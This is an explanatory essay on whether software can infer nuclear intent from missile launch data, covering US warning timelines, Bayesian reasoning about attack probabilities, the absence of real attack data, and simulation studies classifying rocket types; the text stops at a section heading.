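# Can a machine infer nuclear intent from missile launch data?

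## What a warning system measures, and what it would have to infer

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and people that detects rocket launches and tells a government whether any of them threatens it. The United States and Russia built theirs during the Cold War and have run them ever since. The sensors measure where and when a rocket took off, how hot its exhaust is, its speed, height and direction, and how many other rockets are in flight with it. These measurements, and the probable landing point calculated from them, are the rocket's launch data.

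The government being warned wants to know more than the system measures. Space agencies launch rockets to put satellites in orbit, and armies and navies test missiles with dummy warheads. A state at war may fire a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, a single nuclear missile as a threat, or the first of several hundred. Writers on warning systems tend to call all of this "intent", but strictly, intent is what the launching government wants to achieve and what it plans to do next.

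Warning systems have sometimes reported attacks when nobody had launched anything. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) reports that in 1979 a test disk in the live computers of the American warning centre set off a false attack warning, which officials took three minutes to correct. Better equipment and procedures can reduce such errors. But even when the rocket is real and every sensor detects it, what the launch means is still an open question.

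### From ignition to impact

An intercontinental missile fired from Russia at the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) breaks that time down minute by minute. Blair was an outside expert on nuclear command, so the timeline is a reconstruction rather than an official schedule, but its totals agree with those in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing paper for members of Congress.

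A missile's flight begins with the boost phase, the four to seven minutes in which its engines burn. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust from about 36,000 kilometres up. Six American satellites at that height, with smaller ones in lower orbits, can detect a launch anywhere on Earth within seconds, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024); Blair allows a minute for detection. The exhaust's temperature and composition depend on the fuel and motor design, so they also give a first clue to the type of missile.

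The aim point, the predicted landing place of the missile or its warhead, is harder to get at this stage. A ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, and *JP 1-02* (2013), the US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms, defines it by that property. After burnout only gravity and, near the end, air resistance act on the warhead, so anyone who knows its position and velocity at burnout can work out roughly where it will land. Before burnout, nobody outside the launching country knows when the engines will stop, and small differences in timing greatly change the landing point. On an efficient 10,000-kilometre trajectory, each extra metre per second at burnout carries the warhead about six kilometres further. A final stage that accelerates at five times gravity gains about 50 metres per second every second, so one more second of thrust moves the landing point by about 300 kilometres.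 During the boost phase, then, the satellites supply a launch site, a heading and a long strip of possible targets, which shrinks as burnout approaches.

With some weapons, the range of possible targets stays wide for longer. Many missiles have a small last stage that steers several warheads to separate targets. Gliding weapons manoeuvre on the way down. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress had called for, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) expected gliding weapons to make warning harder.

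Radars can detect the missile once it climbs above their horizon, which Blair puts at 10 to 15 minutes after launch. Large early-warning radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track it in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted impact areas. Radars were once the only source of warning, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says they gave 15 minutes' notice. Satellites lengthened that from the early 1970s.

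The decision process starts before the radar data arrive. In Blair's timeline, the warning crews must state their confidence in the threat (none, medium or high) at minute four. If it is medium or high, staff notify the President over the next five minutes. At about minute nine or ten, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the President on the threat and the possible responses. The warheads land between minutes 27 and 30, and to launch American land-based missiles before then, the President has to decide by about minute 17. That leaves seven or eight minutes for the decision, and the Congressional Research Service likewise estimates less than ten.

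A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. By Blair's timeline, that would leave no time for deliberation, because the reports, the briefing and transmitting an order take about 15 minutes by themselves.

The President, who alone can order nuclear use, does not have to fire back inside these windows, because submarines at sea might well survive an attack and could retaliate later. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the fear that a large strike will destroy the land-based missiles and the command system. The Congressional Research Service notes that a more measured attack might leave more time. The time available to decide therefore depends on the kind of attack, which the President needs time to determine.

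### Who assesses a launch

In the United States, the work starts with Space Force crews. Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) assigns the infrared satellites to a squadron at Buckley in Colorado and the ground radars to other squadrons. They send their data to missile warning centres and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. Those centres send warnings and threat assessments to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Canadian prime minister, among others. Much of this is routine. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, a quiet shift at Buckley involves between six and 20 missiles. In some recent wars the combatants have fired hundreds in a day.

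Attack characterization is the official task of describing an attack in progress: who launched, from where, at what, and with how many weapons. The fullest public account of the procedure is the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, though a newer one may have replaced it. It divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a real event from background noise such as the aurora or the glare of the sun. Discrimination means sorting the events that threaten American interests from those that do not. Notification means passing the result to the command centres, with the "who, what, when, and where" that decision-makers need, a list that omits "why".

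The sorting is based on geography. Under the instruction, a missile is a threat if it could endanger North America or the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, American forces, allies or national security interests. The characteristics crews use include location and azimuth, the compass direction of flight. An unarmed test missile that strayed towards Alaska would count as a threat, regardless of intent. The first voice report of a regional launch gives only the reporting unit's call sign, whether there is one launch or several, the nearest country to the launch and, where commanders require it, the areas at risk.

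JP 1-02 defined attack assessment as an evaluation to determine the "potential or actual nature and objectives of an attack". "Objectives" could mean the places under attack or the attacker's aims. If it means the aims, warning staff would have to determine something that the reporting steps do not supply. The Defense Department has since dropped the entry from its dictionary.

Computers do much of the work. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, software gathers the sensor streams, searches them for signs of a launch, and raises an alert when a measurement, such as one showing a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, crosses a preset threshold. It also matches satellite detections with radar tracks. Reuters reports that some notices of short-range launches that do not threaten the United States or its allies can go out automatically,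 while longer-range or more threatening launches need human analysis. Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to speed up the matching and help separate warheads from decoys. General Anthony Cotton, who headed Strategic Command when they wrote, called AI central to modernising the system but said that people would keep the final say on nuclear use.

According to Chambers and colleagues, people apply three checks. Analysts interpret the data and weigh them against the international situation. Two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, must confirm the event. Then a conference of officers and officials compares the sources. The first check already uses information that no sensor measured, since analysts interpret the same track differently in a quiet week than in the middle of a war.

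It is less clear how strictly the two-sensor rule applies in the first minutes. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires both sensors, and Space Operations Command states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Yet in Blair's timeline the President hears of the threat, and probably gets the first briefing, before the radars have detected anything. A 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested a rule that would reconcile these accounts: no significant action follows until a second source confirms the launch, unless one source alone provides early and substantial evidence. If that still holds, the President's first picture of a large attack would be based only on the boost phase, when the aim points are least precise.

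### Four questions inside the word "intent"

A question about a launch's intent may be about what the vehicle is, where it is going, what it carries, or what it is for. Sensors are much better at determining some of these than others.

Warning systems come close to measuring which type of rocket was launched, because heat, acceleration and speed differ between types and software can compare them with recorded examples. Experiments are needed to show how often the comparison succeeds, and its results can be coarse. When Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, Russian radars could show only that its altitude and speed resembled those of an American Trident missile, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000).

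Destination is what they measure best, at least after burnout, when position and velocity fix the path of anything that does not manoeuvre.

A warning system does not measure whether a payload is nuclear. The payload is whatever the rocket carries, such as a nuclear or conventional warhead, a dummy, a satellite or a set of instruments. Radar can track the objects that separate from a missile and help to pick out the warhead, but some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the flight may look much the same. Evidence of a nuclear payload has to come from other sources. When a Russian intermediate-range missile hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, William Alberque of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Reuters that there had been no concern about a nuclear attack because nobody had seen warheads on the move, other forces preparing,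 or activity by the directorate that controls Russia's nuclear weapons. Analysts call such signs indicators, and all of them come before the launch. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions would also show that a warhead was nuclear, but only after it had exploded.

Warning systems do not measure purpose at all. Chambers and colleagues include the question "What did the adversary hope to achieve by employing nuclear weapons?" in their list of what leaders short of time might misread. That question comes up after a nuclear weapon has exploded, when the vehicle, destination and payload are no longer in doubt.

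The launch a government most needs to recognise is an opening attack, the first part of a large nuclear strike. Six other kinds of launch can resemble it. One is a demonstration shot, a single nuclear weapon used mainly to send a message, with little or no military damage intended. Another is a limited strike, a nuclear attack kept deliberately small, with most of the attacker's weapons held back. The top row of the table describes the opening attack, and the rows below it give the answers that would distinguish each of the other launches from it.

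| Launch | Vehicle | Destination | Payload | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening attack | Nuclear-capable missile | Enemy forces, command centres or cities | Nuclear warhead | Start of a large strike |
| Space launch | Often different | Different: orbit | Different | Different |
| Test launch | Same | Usually different: test range or open sea | Different: dummy or instruments | Different |
| Accidental launch | Same | May be the same | May be the same | Different: nobody ordered it |
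| Conventional missile | May be the same | May be the same | Different | Different |
| Demonstration shot | Same | Often different: an empty area | Same | Different |
| Limited strike | Same | May be the same | Same | Different |

A warning system identifies space launches and tests mainly by their destination, which takes a few minutes to determine. A rocket going to orbit needs only about a tenth more speed than an intercontinental missile, so the two can look alike until late in the burn. Governments often shorten the wait by giving other states advance notice, called a launch notification.

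The sensors help less with the cases further down the table. A missile launched through a fault or a mistaken order, with a warhead fitted and a target loaded, would produce the same launch data as one fired on purpose. A conventional missile differs from a nuclear one in its payload, whose contents the sensors cannot detect. A limited strike may match the opening attack in the first three columns.

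The number of missiles launched helps distinguish a small strike from a large one mainly when the number is high. Hundreds of missiles in the air rule out a small strike, but two could be the start of a large one, because an attacker might first fire a few missiles from submarines at the capital or the command centres and send the main force afterwards. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time. Telling the two kinds of strike apart in those first minutes depends on knowing whether the main force will follow, and launch data cover only missiles already launched.

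## What probability theory says launch data can show

Whether two missiles in the air are a small strike or the start of a large one is a question about causes, and a warning crew can see only some of the effects. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to reason from effects back to causes. It combines two numbers. The prior is the probability that somebody gives an explanation before the new data arrive. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one explanation than under another. Written as odds, a probability of 20% is 1 to 4, and in that form the rule is a single multiplication:

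posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after accounting for the data. Launch data can change the odds only by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio. That ratio may be in the thousands for some of the questions a warning centre faces and about two for others. The two examples below use invented numbers to show the difference.

### Test or attack

Suppose an adversary launches a long-range missile and, after burnout, its predicted aim point lies on the observing state's home territory. If the launch is an attack, the probability of that prediction might be 95 percent, allowing for breakdowns and bad tracking. If it is a test, the probability is much lower, because states fire their test missiles at ranges or open sea. Say one test in 10,000 strays that far or appears to. The likelihood ratio of attack to test is then 0.95 divided by 0.0001, or 9,500.

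In a calm week, an official might put the chance that any given launch is an attack at one in a million. Multiplying those odds by 9,500 gives a probability of about 1%. In a bad crisis, the same official might start from one in a hundred, and the same sensor reading of an identical missile would then give about 99%.

Of 100 million launches in calm weeks, 100 would be attacks, and 95 of those would produce the alarming reading. The rest would be tests, and one in 10,000 of them, about 10,000 in all, would produce it too. So about 1% of the launches that produce the reading, 95 of roughly 10,100, would be attacks. Given the reading, an attack and a test would be equally likely if the prior probability of an attack were about one in 9,500.

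The American system requires confirmation by a second kind of sensor, but this is of limited help here. A radar would expose a stray reading caused by a satellite error. If the test missile really has strayed, however, the radar will confirm the satellite's report, and both will be correct. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, includes a related warning that two sources required to be independent may still share an error unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty comes from.

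Officials will often disagree about the prior. Suppose a hopeful adviser puts it at one in a million, a fearful one puts it at one in a hundred, and the President has no idea which of them is right. Bayes' rule requires the President to average the two priors, which gives about one in 200, and the reading then raises the probability of attack to 98%. Averaging the advisers' conclusions, 1% and 99%, would wrongly give 50%, because it ignores what the reading shows about the advisers. The reading would be far less surprising if the fearful adviser were right, so it is evidence for that adviser's prior. With a likelihood ratio this large, doubt about the prior moves the answer towards the fearful adviser's conclusion.

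People can also count the prior twice. The supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares strategic intelligence, meaning what a government already knows about an adversary's plans and preparations, to a Bayesian prior. It quotes a 1993 book by Blair on how NORAD used this intelligence. By Blair's account, NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence report. Blair worried that tension plus one faulty sensor could lead NORAD to report an attack.

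Counting a crisis twice can also inflate the estimated probability of an attack, even when the sensors work. Suppose a crisis makes an attack 100 times more likely. The prior rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the aim-point reading then gives roughly even odds of an attack. But if NORAD has already allowed for the crisis in its confidence level, and the President's advisers allow for it again, the effective prior becomes one in 100 and the estimate goes back to 99%.

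### One missile, three kinds of attack

The next calculation assumes officials know that a nuclear missile is on its way and the sensors show only one. A demonstration shot uses one weapon by definition, so under that explanation the probability of seeing one missile is 1.0. A limited strike might use one or several, so I assume a probability of 0.3. An opening attack might begin with a single missile or with hundreds, so I assume 0.5. The posterior for each explanation is its prior times its probability, divided by the sum of the three products. The hopeful adviser's products are 0.2, 0.12 and 0.2, which add up to 0.52.

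| Kind of attack | Probability of seeing one missile | Hopeful adviser: before | After | Fearful adviser: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration shot | 1.0 | 20% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| Limited strike | 0.3 | 40% | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| Opening attack | 0.5 | 40% | 38% | 80% | 81% |

The fearful adviser's probability for the main worry has risen only from 80% to 81%. The hopeful adviser now thinks a demonstration shot and an opening attack are equally likely. Both saw the same data, and each based their conclusion mostly on what they already believed about the adversary.

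The ratio between a demonstration shot and an opening attack is only two, because on these numbers an opening attack looks like a single missile half the time. A ratio gets large when one explanation makes the data very improbable, as when a missile heading for one's own capital is explained as a test. A lone missile isn't very improbable as the start of a war.

The 0.5 is also a belief about the adversary. An analyst convinced that this adversary would launch everything it had at the outset might use 0.05 instead, and the fearful adviser's probabilities would then be 37%, 33% and 30%. In the test-or-attack case the likelihoods rested on ballistics and on where states put their test ranges, but here they depend on an analyst's view of the adversary's war plan, so that view affects the likelihoods as well as the prior.

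Officials would get more data if they could wait. Suppose that ten minutes after the first missile there is still no second one, and that the probability of this silence is 1.0 for a demonstration shot, 0.2 for a limited strike and 0.1 for an opening attack. Each adviser can then apply the rule again, starting from the "after" figures in the table, and the fearful adviser's 81% falls to about 40%. But Blair's timeline leaves the President less than ten minutes to decide. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the choice between acting and waiting, using Pearl Harbor as its case. An analyst who has seen some signals must either alert a superior now or wait to learn more, and the best time to give the alert depends on both the probabilities and how fast the crisis is moving.

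### No attacks to learn from

The probabilities for attacks cannot be estimated from past cases, because no state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. The bombs of 1945 were dropped from aircraft. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, considered software that would warn of a coming first strike and found "zero actual data" on what its reliable signs would be. They concluded that analysts who write the rules by hand may not know the right signs, and that a system that learns from examples has none to learn from, so at best it can flag behaviour as unusual. They added that a state preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to retaliate against a strike it fears.

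Attacks with long-range or nuclear missiles are scarce, and more launches of other kinds don't make up for that. Missile launches in general are common. A quiet shift at the American satellite squadron handles between six and 20 missiles, so the crews see thousands a year. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates the problem when it says that missile launches are too infrequent to train a warning system well.

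Designers therefore have to tune warning systems on tests. Turner (1969) gave the reason in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Confrontations that stop short of general war can provide a track record for a system that forecasts crises, which Turner called strategic warning, but not for one that detects an attack already under way. Users of the second kind of system must infer its performance from limited trials, which draw partly on other countries' missile tests.

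Tests are good evidence for some of the numbers above. To be 95% sure from experience alone that no more than one test in 10,000 seems to head for home territory, a warning centre would need to watch about 30,000 tests without one such case, though physics and knowledge of the test ranges can replace much of that observation. The 0.95 for an attack can't come from experience at all, but it rests mostly on physics, since a missile fired at a city heads for the city. The lack of attack data therefore does little harm to the test-or-attack calculation, but it seriously weakens the calculation with three kinds of attack, because no number of tests can show how an adversary would choose to begin a war.

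Turner's paper also shows how easily a specification can hide that choice. Its example, which uses hypothetical figures, defines an attack as at least a certain number of launches at the United States within a certain number of minutes. It sets a minimum probability that the system would warn of such an attack, and a maximum probability that it would give the same warning for a handful of harmless launches, such as satellites and tests. A likelihood ratio uses these two probabilities, but the specification has no prior, and its definition of an attack excludes a single missile, whatever its purpose.

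Simulation is the obvious substitute for missing data. Falcone and colleagues expected designers of learning systems to rely on it, but noted that a simulated foreign missile is only as accurate as the intelligence about the real one. For example, a system trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. Later tests could catch that kind of error, at least for the missile itself, and experiments can measure how well classifiers do on simulated flights. But whoever simulates an opening attack must first decide what one looks like, and a system trained on the simulation will learn that decision as if it were a fact.

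The absence of attacks is evidence about the prior. *What Are the Odds* (2013), an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, calls classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for estimates from so little data and uses Bayesian methods instead. A simple Bayesian estimate starts by treating every yearly probability of a nuclear missile attack, from zero to 100%, as equally plausible. After 65 years without an attack, the average estimate is 1 in 67, or about 1.5% a year. Dividing that by some 10,000 observed launches a year gives between one and two in a million per launch, close to the hopeful adviser's figure.

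This result is unreliable because its starting assumption implies an average 50% chance of attack per year before any evidence, which few people would defend. The result is also an average over every rocket launched in a year, most of which nobody would take for an attack on the United States. An official needs the prior for a single launch from a particular place on a particular day.

### When the adversary can choose what to show

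The examples so far treat a launch as independent of who is watching, but a government planning an attack knows that others are watching. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) discussed software for predicting what an enemy will do on the battlefield. They argued that a capable adversary is likely to conceal its plans and plant deceptions, and that inferring intent and detecting deception had to go together.

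When an adversary makes attacks look like satellite launches, the likelihood ratio moves towards one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a pattern of launch data appears in 99% of satellite launches and one attack in 1,000. The pattern is then nearly 1,000 times more likely from a satellite launch, so seeing it is very reassuring. If the adversary could make half of its attacks look that way, the ratio would drop to about two. A warning system tuned on honest satellite launches would still use the old ratio, and its records would not show the change because the adversary has not yet attacked.

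Burnout limits how long an attacker can disguise a missile's destination, at least for an ordinary ballistic missile. The deception gains the attacker some minutes, which may matter a great deal when the defender has fewer than 30. Burnout doesn't limit deception about purpose, because a lone missile can fly the same path whether or not more will follow.

Kott and Ownby also describe CADET, a program that drew up detailed battle plans for US Army brigades, including the enemy's likely reactions. Nine officers graded its plans and those of human staffs without knowing which were which. CADET averaged 4.2 and the humans 4.4, a statistically insignificant difference, and its users needed about 0.4 person-hours per plan instead of 16. The officers never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, yet it did not reason about concealment or deception, and Kott and Ownby call its apparent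 foresight "largely an illusion". Expert approval is therefore weak evidence that software can cope with an opponent who is trying to fool it.

### Confidence that nobody can check

Classification software usually attaches a score to its answer, such as 90%. The score is calibrated if answers scored 90% are right nine times in ten. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but it can't be checked for nuclear missile attacks because there have been none to count.

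Past launches can help test whether a system overestimates the chance of an attack. Suppose ten ambiguous launches all turned out to be harmless. A system that gave each launch a 1% chance of being an attack would imply about a 90% probability of that result, while one that gave each a 20% chance would imply only 11%. Decades of harmless launches therefore count against systems that overestimate the chance of an attack, but they can't show whether either system would give a real attack a high probability.

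A long record without an attack can even mislead. A system that always reported "no attack", whatever the data, would have had a perfect record since the invention of the missile. Falcone and colleagues point out that a system that reports "no attack" will nearly always be right, and its operators may come to think it more accurate than it is.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide how much to trust such a score when the satellite warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the system showed the strike with the "highest" confidence, while Petrov put the odds at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Both the label and Petrov's estimate can be defensible, because the label may have described the quality of the reading, while Petrov had to judge whether there was a war. With a likelihood ratio of 9,500, a person who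 ends up at 50/50 must have put the odds of an attack at about one in 9,500 before the alert.

The 2023 National Academies study distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that a single score combines. One is randomness, such as whether a radar with a known false alarm rate will produce a false alarm tonight. The other is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing an adversary's goals. Engineers can measure a sensor's error rate more precisely by testing the sensor. Only intelligence work can reduce ignorance about goals, and the study notes that it may instead increase the uncertainty by revealing possibilities that nobody had considered. A classifier's 90% usually refers to the kinds of errors it made on its test data. An official who reads it as a 90% probability about the adversary's purpose is using it in a way that no one has tested.

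### What the published models assumed

Several researchers have built probability models of nuclear warning, focusing on false alarms. The assumptions they had to make show how little evidence modellers have.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled the American command system as a chain of sensors, communication links and computers that can each fail. They compared four policies, ranging from retaliating only after warheads have landed to launching on warning. For each, they calculated the probability of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond, to show the trade-off involved in moving away from waiting for warheads to land. The model included the steps for authorising a launch and what they called a "very crude" analysis of how many weapons would survive a first strike.

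Paté-Cornell returned to the subject in the 1990s with Fischbeck. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies Bayes' rule to signals from radars and satellites, which may miss an attack or report one that isn't there. It defines probability as a degree of belief, so a probability can be assigned even where there is no frequency to measure. Because there is so little evidence, the figures may be "fuzzy". It also considers how decision-makers should treat uncertainty about the probabilities themselves when the stakes are as high as an accidental nuclear attack. The example of the two disagreeing advisers is a small case of that problem.

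The main paper by Barrett and colleagues is the most explicit about its inputs. They estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook something else for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must coincide for an accident to happen, and ran it 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Some inputs came from records of American crews' conferences on possible missile warnings. Between 1977 and 1983, crews held between 43 and 255 of these a year, and either none or two a year of the more serious kind.

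For events that had never happened, they used the method in the 65-year calculation above. They began with every probability equally plausible, then counted the occasions on which the event could have occurred and did not. After n such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They needed, among other things, the probability that leaders would launch in response to a mistaken warning that had reached the highest level. For calm times they found one relevant occasion, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch, so the average estimate is one in three. For a crisis they found none, so it is one in two. These estimates reflect how little evidence there is and are not findings about presidents.

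Their median result was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the runs fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. They rounded to one significant digit to avoid implying false precision, and advised readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any particular value. When they changed an assumption about leaders' priors, so that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell by two thirds, to 0.3%.

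A quirk of the model used by Barrett and colleagues illustrates the shortage of data. When they entered fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. Fewer past alarms meant fewer cases in which officers had correctly stopped an alarm from going further, so the model's estimate of the chance that each new alarm would do so rose.

All these models estimate whether there is an attack, but none distinguishes between demonstration shots, limited strikes and opening attacks, where the likelihood ratios become small. Governments do not seem to have filled this gap, at least in public. A later report by Barrett for RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing even the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War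 and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) gives a similar picture, based on briefings with officials. Most of the methods it lists agencies using for nuclear war are intelligence assessments, war games or structured discussions among analysts, and only one entry mentions probabilistic models.

### What consistency is worth

Software is still better suited than people to this arithmetic. When an accurate test for a rare disease comes back positive, most people greatly overestimate the chance that the patient has it, because they neglect how rare the disease is. A warning crew looking at an alarming track in a calm week faces the same kind of problem. Software can multiply correctly at any hour, and it gives the same answer for the same track.

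The best argument for software is that it can assess a track separately from the prior probability of an attack. A frightened officer may see a doubtful track as threatening and then also report that the times are dangerous, so the danger counts twice. A program that only compares the track with recorded launches gives the same likelihood ratio in a quiet week as during a war, and officials can then account for the world situation once, and openly.

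This helps when the ratio is large and is based on physics or many recorded launches, as it is for the type of rocket and its destination. It also helps when hundreds of tracks arrive together and no crew could weigh them all in time. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expected automation to help sort large amounts of data quickly and pick out threats and false cues, but they thought combining many such signs into a probability of attack was extremely difficult.

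A program helps much less when somebody had to guess the likelihoods. If it uses 0.5 for the opening attack and the right figure is 0.05, it will make the same error at every console and on every shift, whereas human crews at least make different mistakes. Users might not notice the error. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more errors than people without one. They missed problems that the aid did not flag, and followed it when their own training suggested danger. In other experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people trusted automation too little, preferring a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better.

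Horowitz and colleagues suggested that Petrov's system would have been safer if it had reported the flash it measured instead of a "launch" and "missile strike". But a human would then have to interpret the flash, adding a step when there are only minutes to respond.

Instead of a verdict, a program could report the prior probability at which its verdict would change. For the missile heading towards home territory, it would report that an attack is the likelier explanation for anyone who, before the launch, thought the chance of one was better than about one in 9,500. This is useful because nearly everyone would put the chance above that threshold in a serious crisis and below it in a calm week. For the lone nuclear missile, the program would report that a demonstration shot is likelier than an opening attack for anyone who already thought it more than half as likely as an opening attack.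 Reasonable advisers could disagree about whether it meets that threshold, and more launch data of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, whether it is political or technical.

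## Experiments that tell rocket types apart

A likelihood ratio is useful to a warning crew only if somebody has measured how often the program that produced it is right. Researchers can measure this for rocket type, because satellite launchers and test missiles fly often and engineers can simulate many other flights. They label each flight with the correct answer, such as "satellite launcher". A learning system then finds the patterns that go with each label, and the researchers test it on flights they held back from training.

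### Three kinds of rocket in a simulator

The most detailed of these experiments is in López García's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, written during an internship at the aerospace company GMV. López García simulated about 22,500 flights. About 7,000 were ballistic missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 13,000 km, the intercontinental ones modelled on the American Minuteman III. Another 8,500 were anti-satellite weapons that climb straight from the ground to hit a satellite in low orbit, modelled on the interceptor India tested in 2019. The remaining 7,000 were space launches by the American Falcon 9, the Russian Soyuz 2.1a and the Chinese Long March 7.

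López García compared rockets at the same height rather than at the same time after launch, because a crew that has just detected a rocket may not know when it took off. The comparison used speed, acceleration and flight-path angle, which is the angle between the direction of travel and the horizontal.

The program uses a nearest-neighbour method. It works as if there were a chart for each height, with one axis for each of the three numbers. Every simulated flight adds one point to the chart for, say, 50 km. When an unknown rocket reaches 50 km, the program finds the 25 simulated points closest to it and counts how many belong to each type, giving closer points more weight. If about 20 of the 25 are missiles, it reports a probability of roughly 80% that the rocket is a missile. Using 5 or 55 points instead of 25 gave similar results.

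López García tested the method on 1,000 flights picked at random from outside the reference library. With speed and angle alone, accuracy fell as the rockets climbed towards about 100 km and then recovered. The three types form separate clusters on the chart at low heights, but the clusters overlap near 100 km because a missile and a satellite launcher can pass through that height at similar speeds and angles. The clusters separate again higher up, as the launcher levels out towards orbit and keeps gaining speed.

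The program's most common mistake, and the most dangerous for a warning centre, was to classify ballistic missiles as space launchers. Adding acceleration to its inputs improved accuracy at every height, because two rockets at the same speed and angle may be accelerating at quite different rates.

### How the evidence adds up during a flight

López García's final version multiplies the probabilities from every reading so far. A program that uses only the latest reading loses the information from earlier ones, when the types were easier to tell apart. In practice, the final version adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a computer rounds the product of many small numbers to zero.

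An example with invented numbers shows how this helps near 100 km. Suppose each of ten early readings gives 80% for a missile and 20% for a space launcher. Each reading multiplies the odds by four, so after ten the odds are about a million to one for a missile. The rocket then enters the region where the clusters overlap, and five readings in a row give 40% for a missile and 60% for a launcher. Each of these multiplies the odds by two thirds, which leaves them at about 140,000 to one. A program using only the latest reading would now classify the rocket as a space launcher, but the accumulated score still strongly favours a missile.

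With perfect data, this version classified every test flight correctly at several heights. At the others, its only errors were mixing up ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The two can follow similar paths for part of the boost phase, and neither has to level out and reach orbital speed as a satellite launcher does.

The accumulated probabilities are much less trustworthy than the labels. The program multiplies probabilities as if each reading were independent evidence, but a rocket that is unusually fast at 40 km will also be unusually fast at 41 km, so ten readings a second apart may provide little more information than one or two. The mix of flights in the library also acts as a prior, and the program counts it again at every reading. Suppose the readings did not help distinguish missiles from anti-satellite weapons. The neighbours would then split on average as the library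 does, with 7,000 missile flights to 8,500 anti-satellite flights. After 60 such readings, one minute of flight at the rate López García used, the program would favour an anti-satellite weapon by more than 100,000 to one.

The mix of real launches is very different from the library's. The thesis lists only a few dozen known or suspected American tests of such weapons between 1959 and 2008, while the world now launches satellites about 300 times a year. A warning centre would need to remove the effect of the library's mix from the score before adding its own prior.

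The test was also easier than it looks, because most of the 1,000 test flights closely matched flights in the library. López García made many of the flights by turning one trajectory to every compass heading, which has little effect on a rocket's speed, angle or acceleration at a given height. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the program recognises designs already in its library.

### What sensor noise does to an early answer

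López García then replaced the perfect data with simulated measurements from six satellites about 36,000 km above the equator. The satellites detect a rocket once it is above most of the cloud, at around 10 km. Each satellite measures only the direction to the rocket, so the program needs at least two satellites to locate the rocket. Their lines of sight never quite meet, so the program chooses the point closest to all of them. It then calculates speed from the change in position and acceleration from the change in speed.

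Each of these steps magnifies the errors. López García took 15 to 60 microradians as typical angular errors for such sensors, and at 36,000 km, 15 microradians is about half a kilometre. If each position has that error, a speed calculated from two positions ten seconds apart is typically wrong by about 75 metres per second. An acceleration calculated from three positions at the same spacing is typically wrong by about 13 metres per second squared, more than the pull of gravity. Averaging many readings reduces the errors but takes time.

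In the noisy tests, accuracy was lowest at low heights and good once the rocket had climbed far enough, so López García concluded that answers below a minimum height are unreliable. Noise therefore does the most damage at the heights where the clusters are well separated and the accumulating program gets some of its best evidence. Most errors at 15 microradians were still confusions between missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and accumulating the readings was still more accurate than using only the latest one.

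Real warning satellites have the advantage of also measuring the brightness of the exhaust, which changes with height and when one stage takes over from another. The simulation left this out, and it also ignored clouds above 10 km and gaps in coverage.

### Real launches from company webcasts

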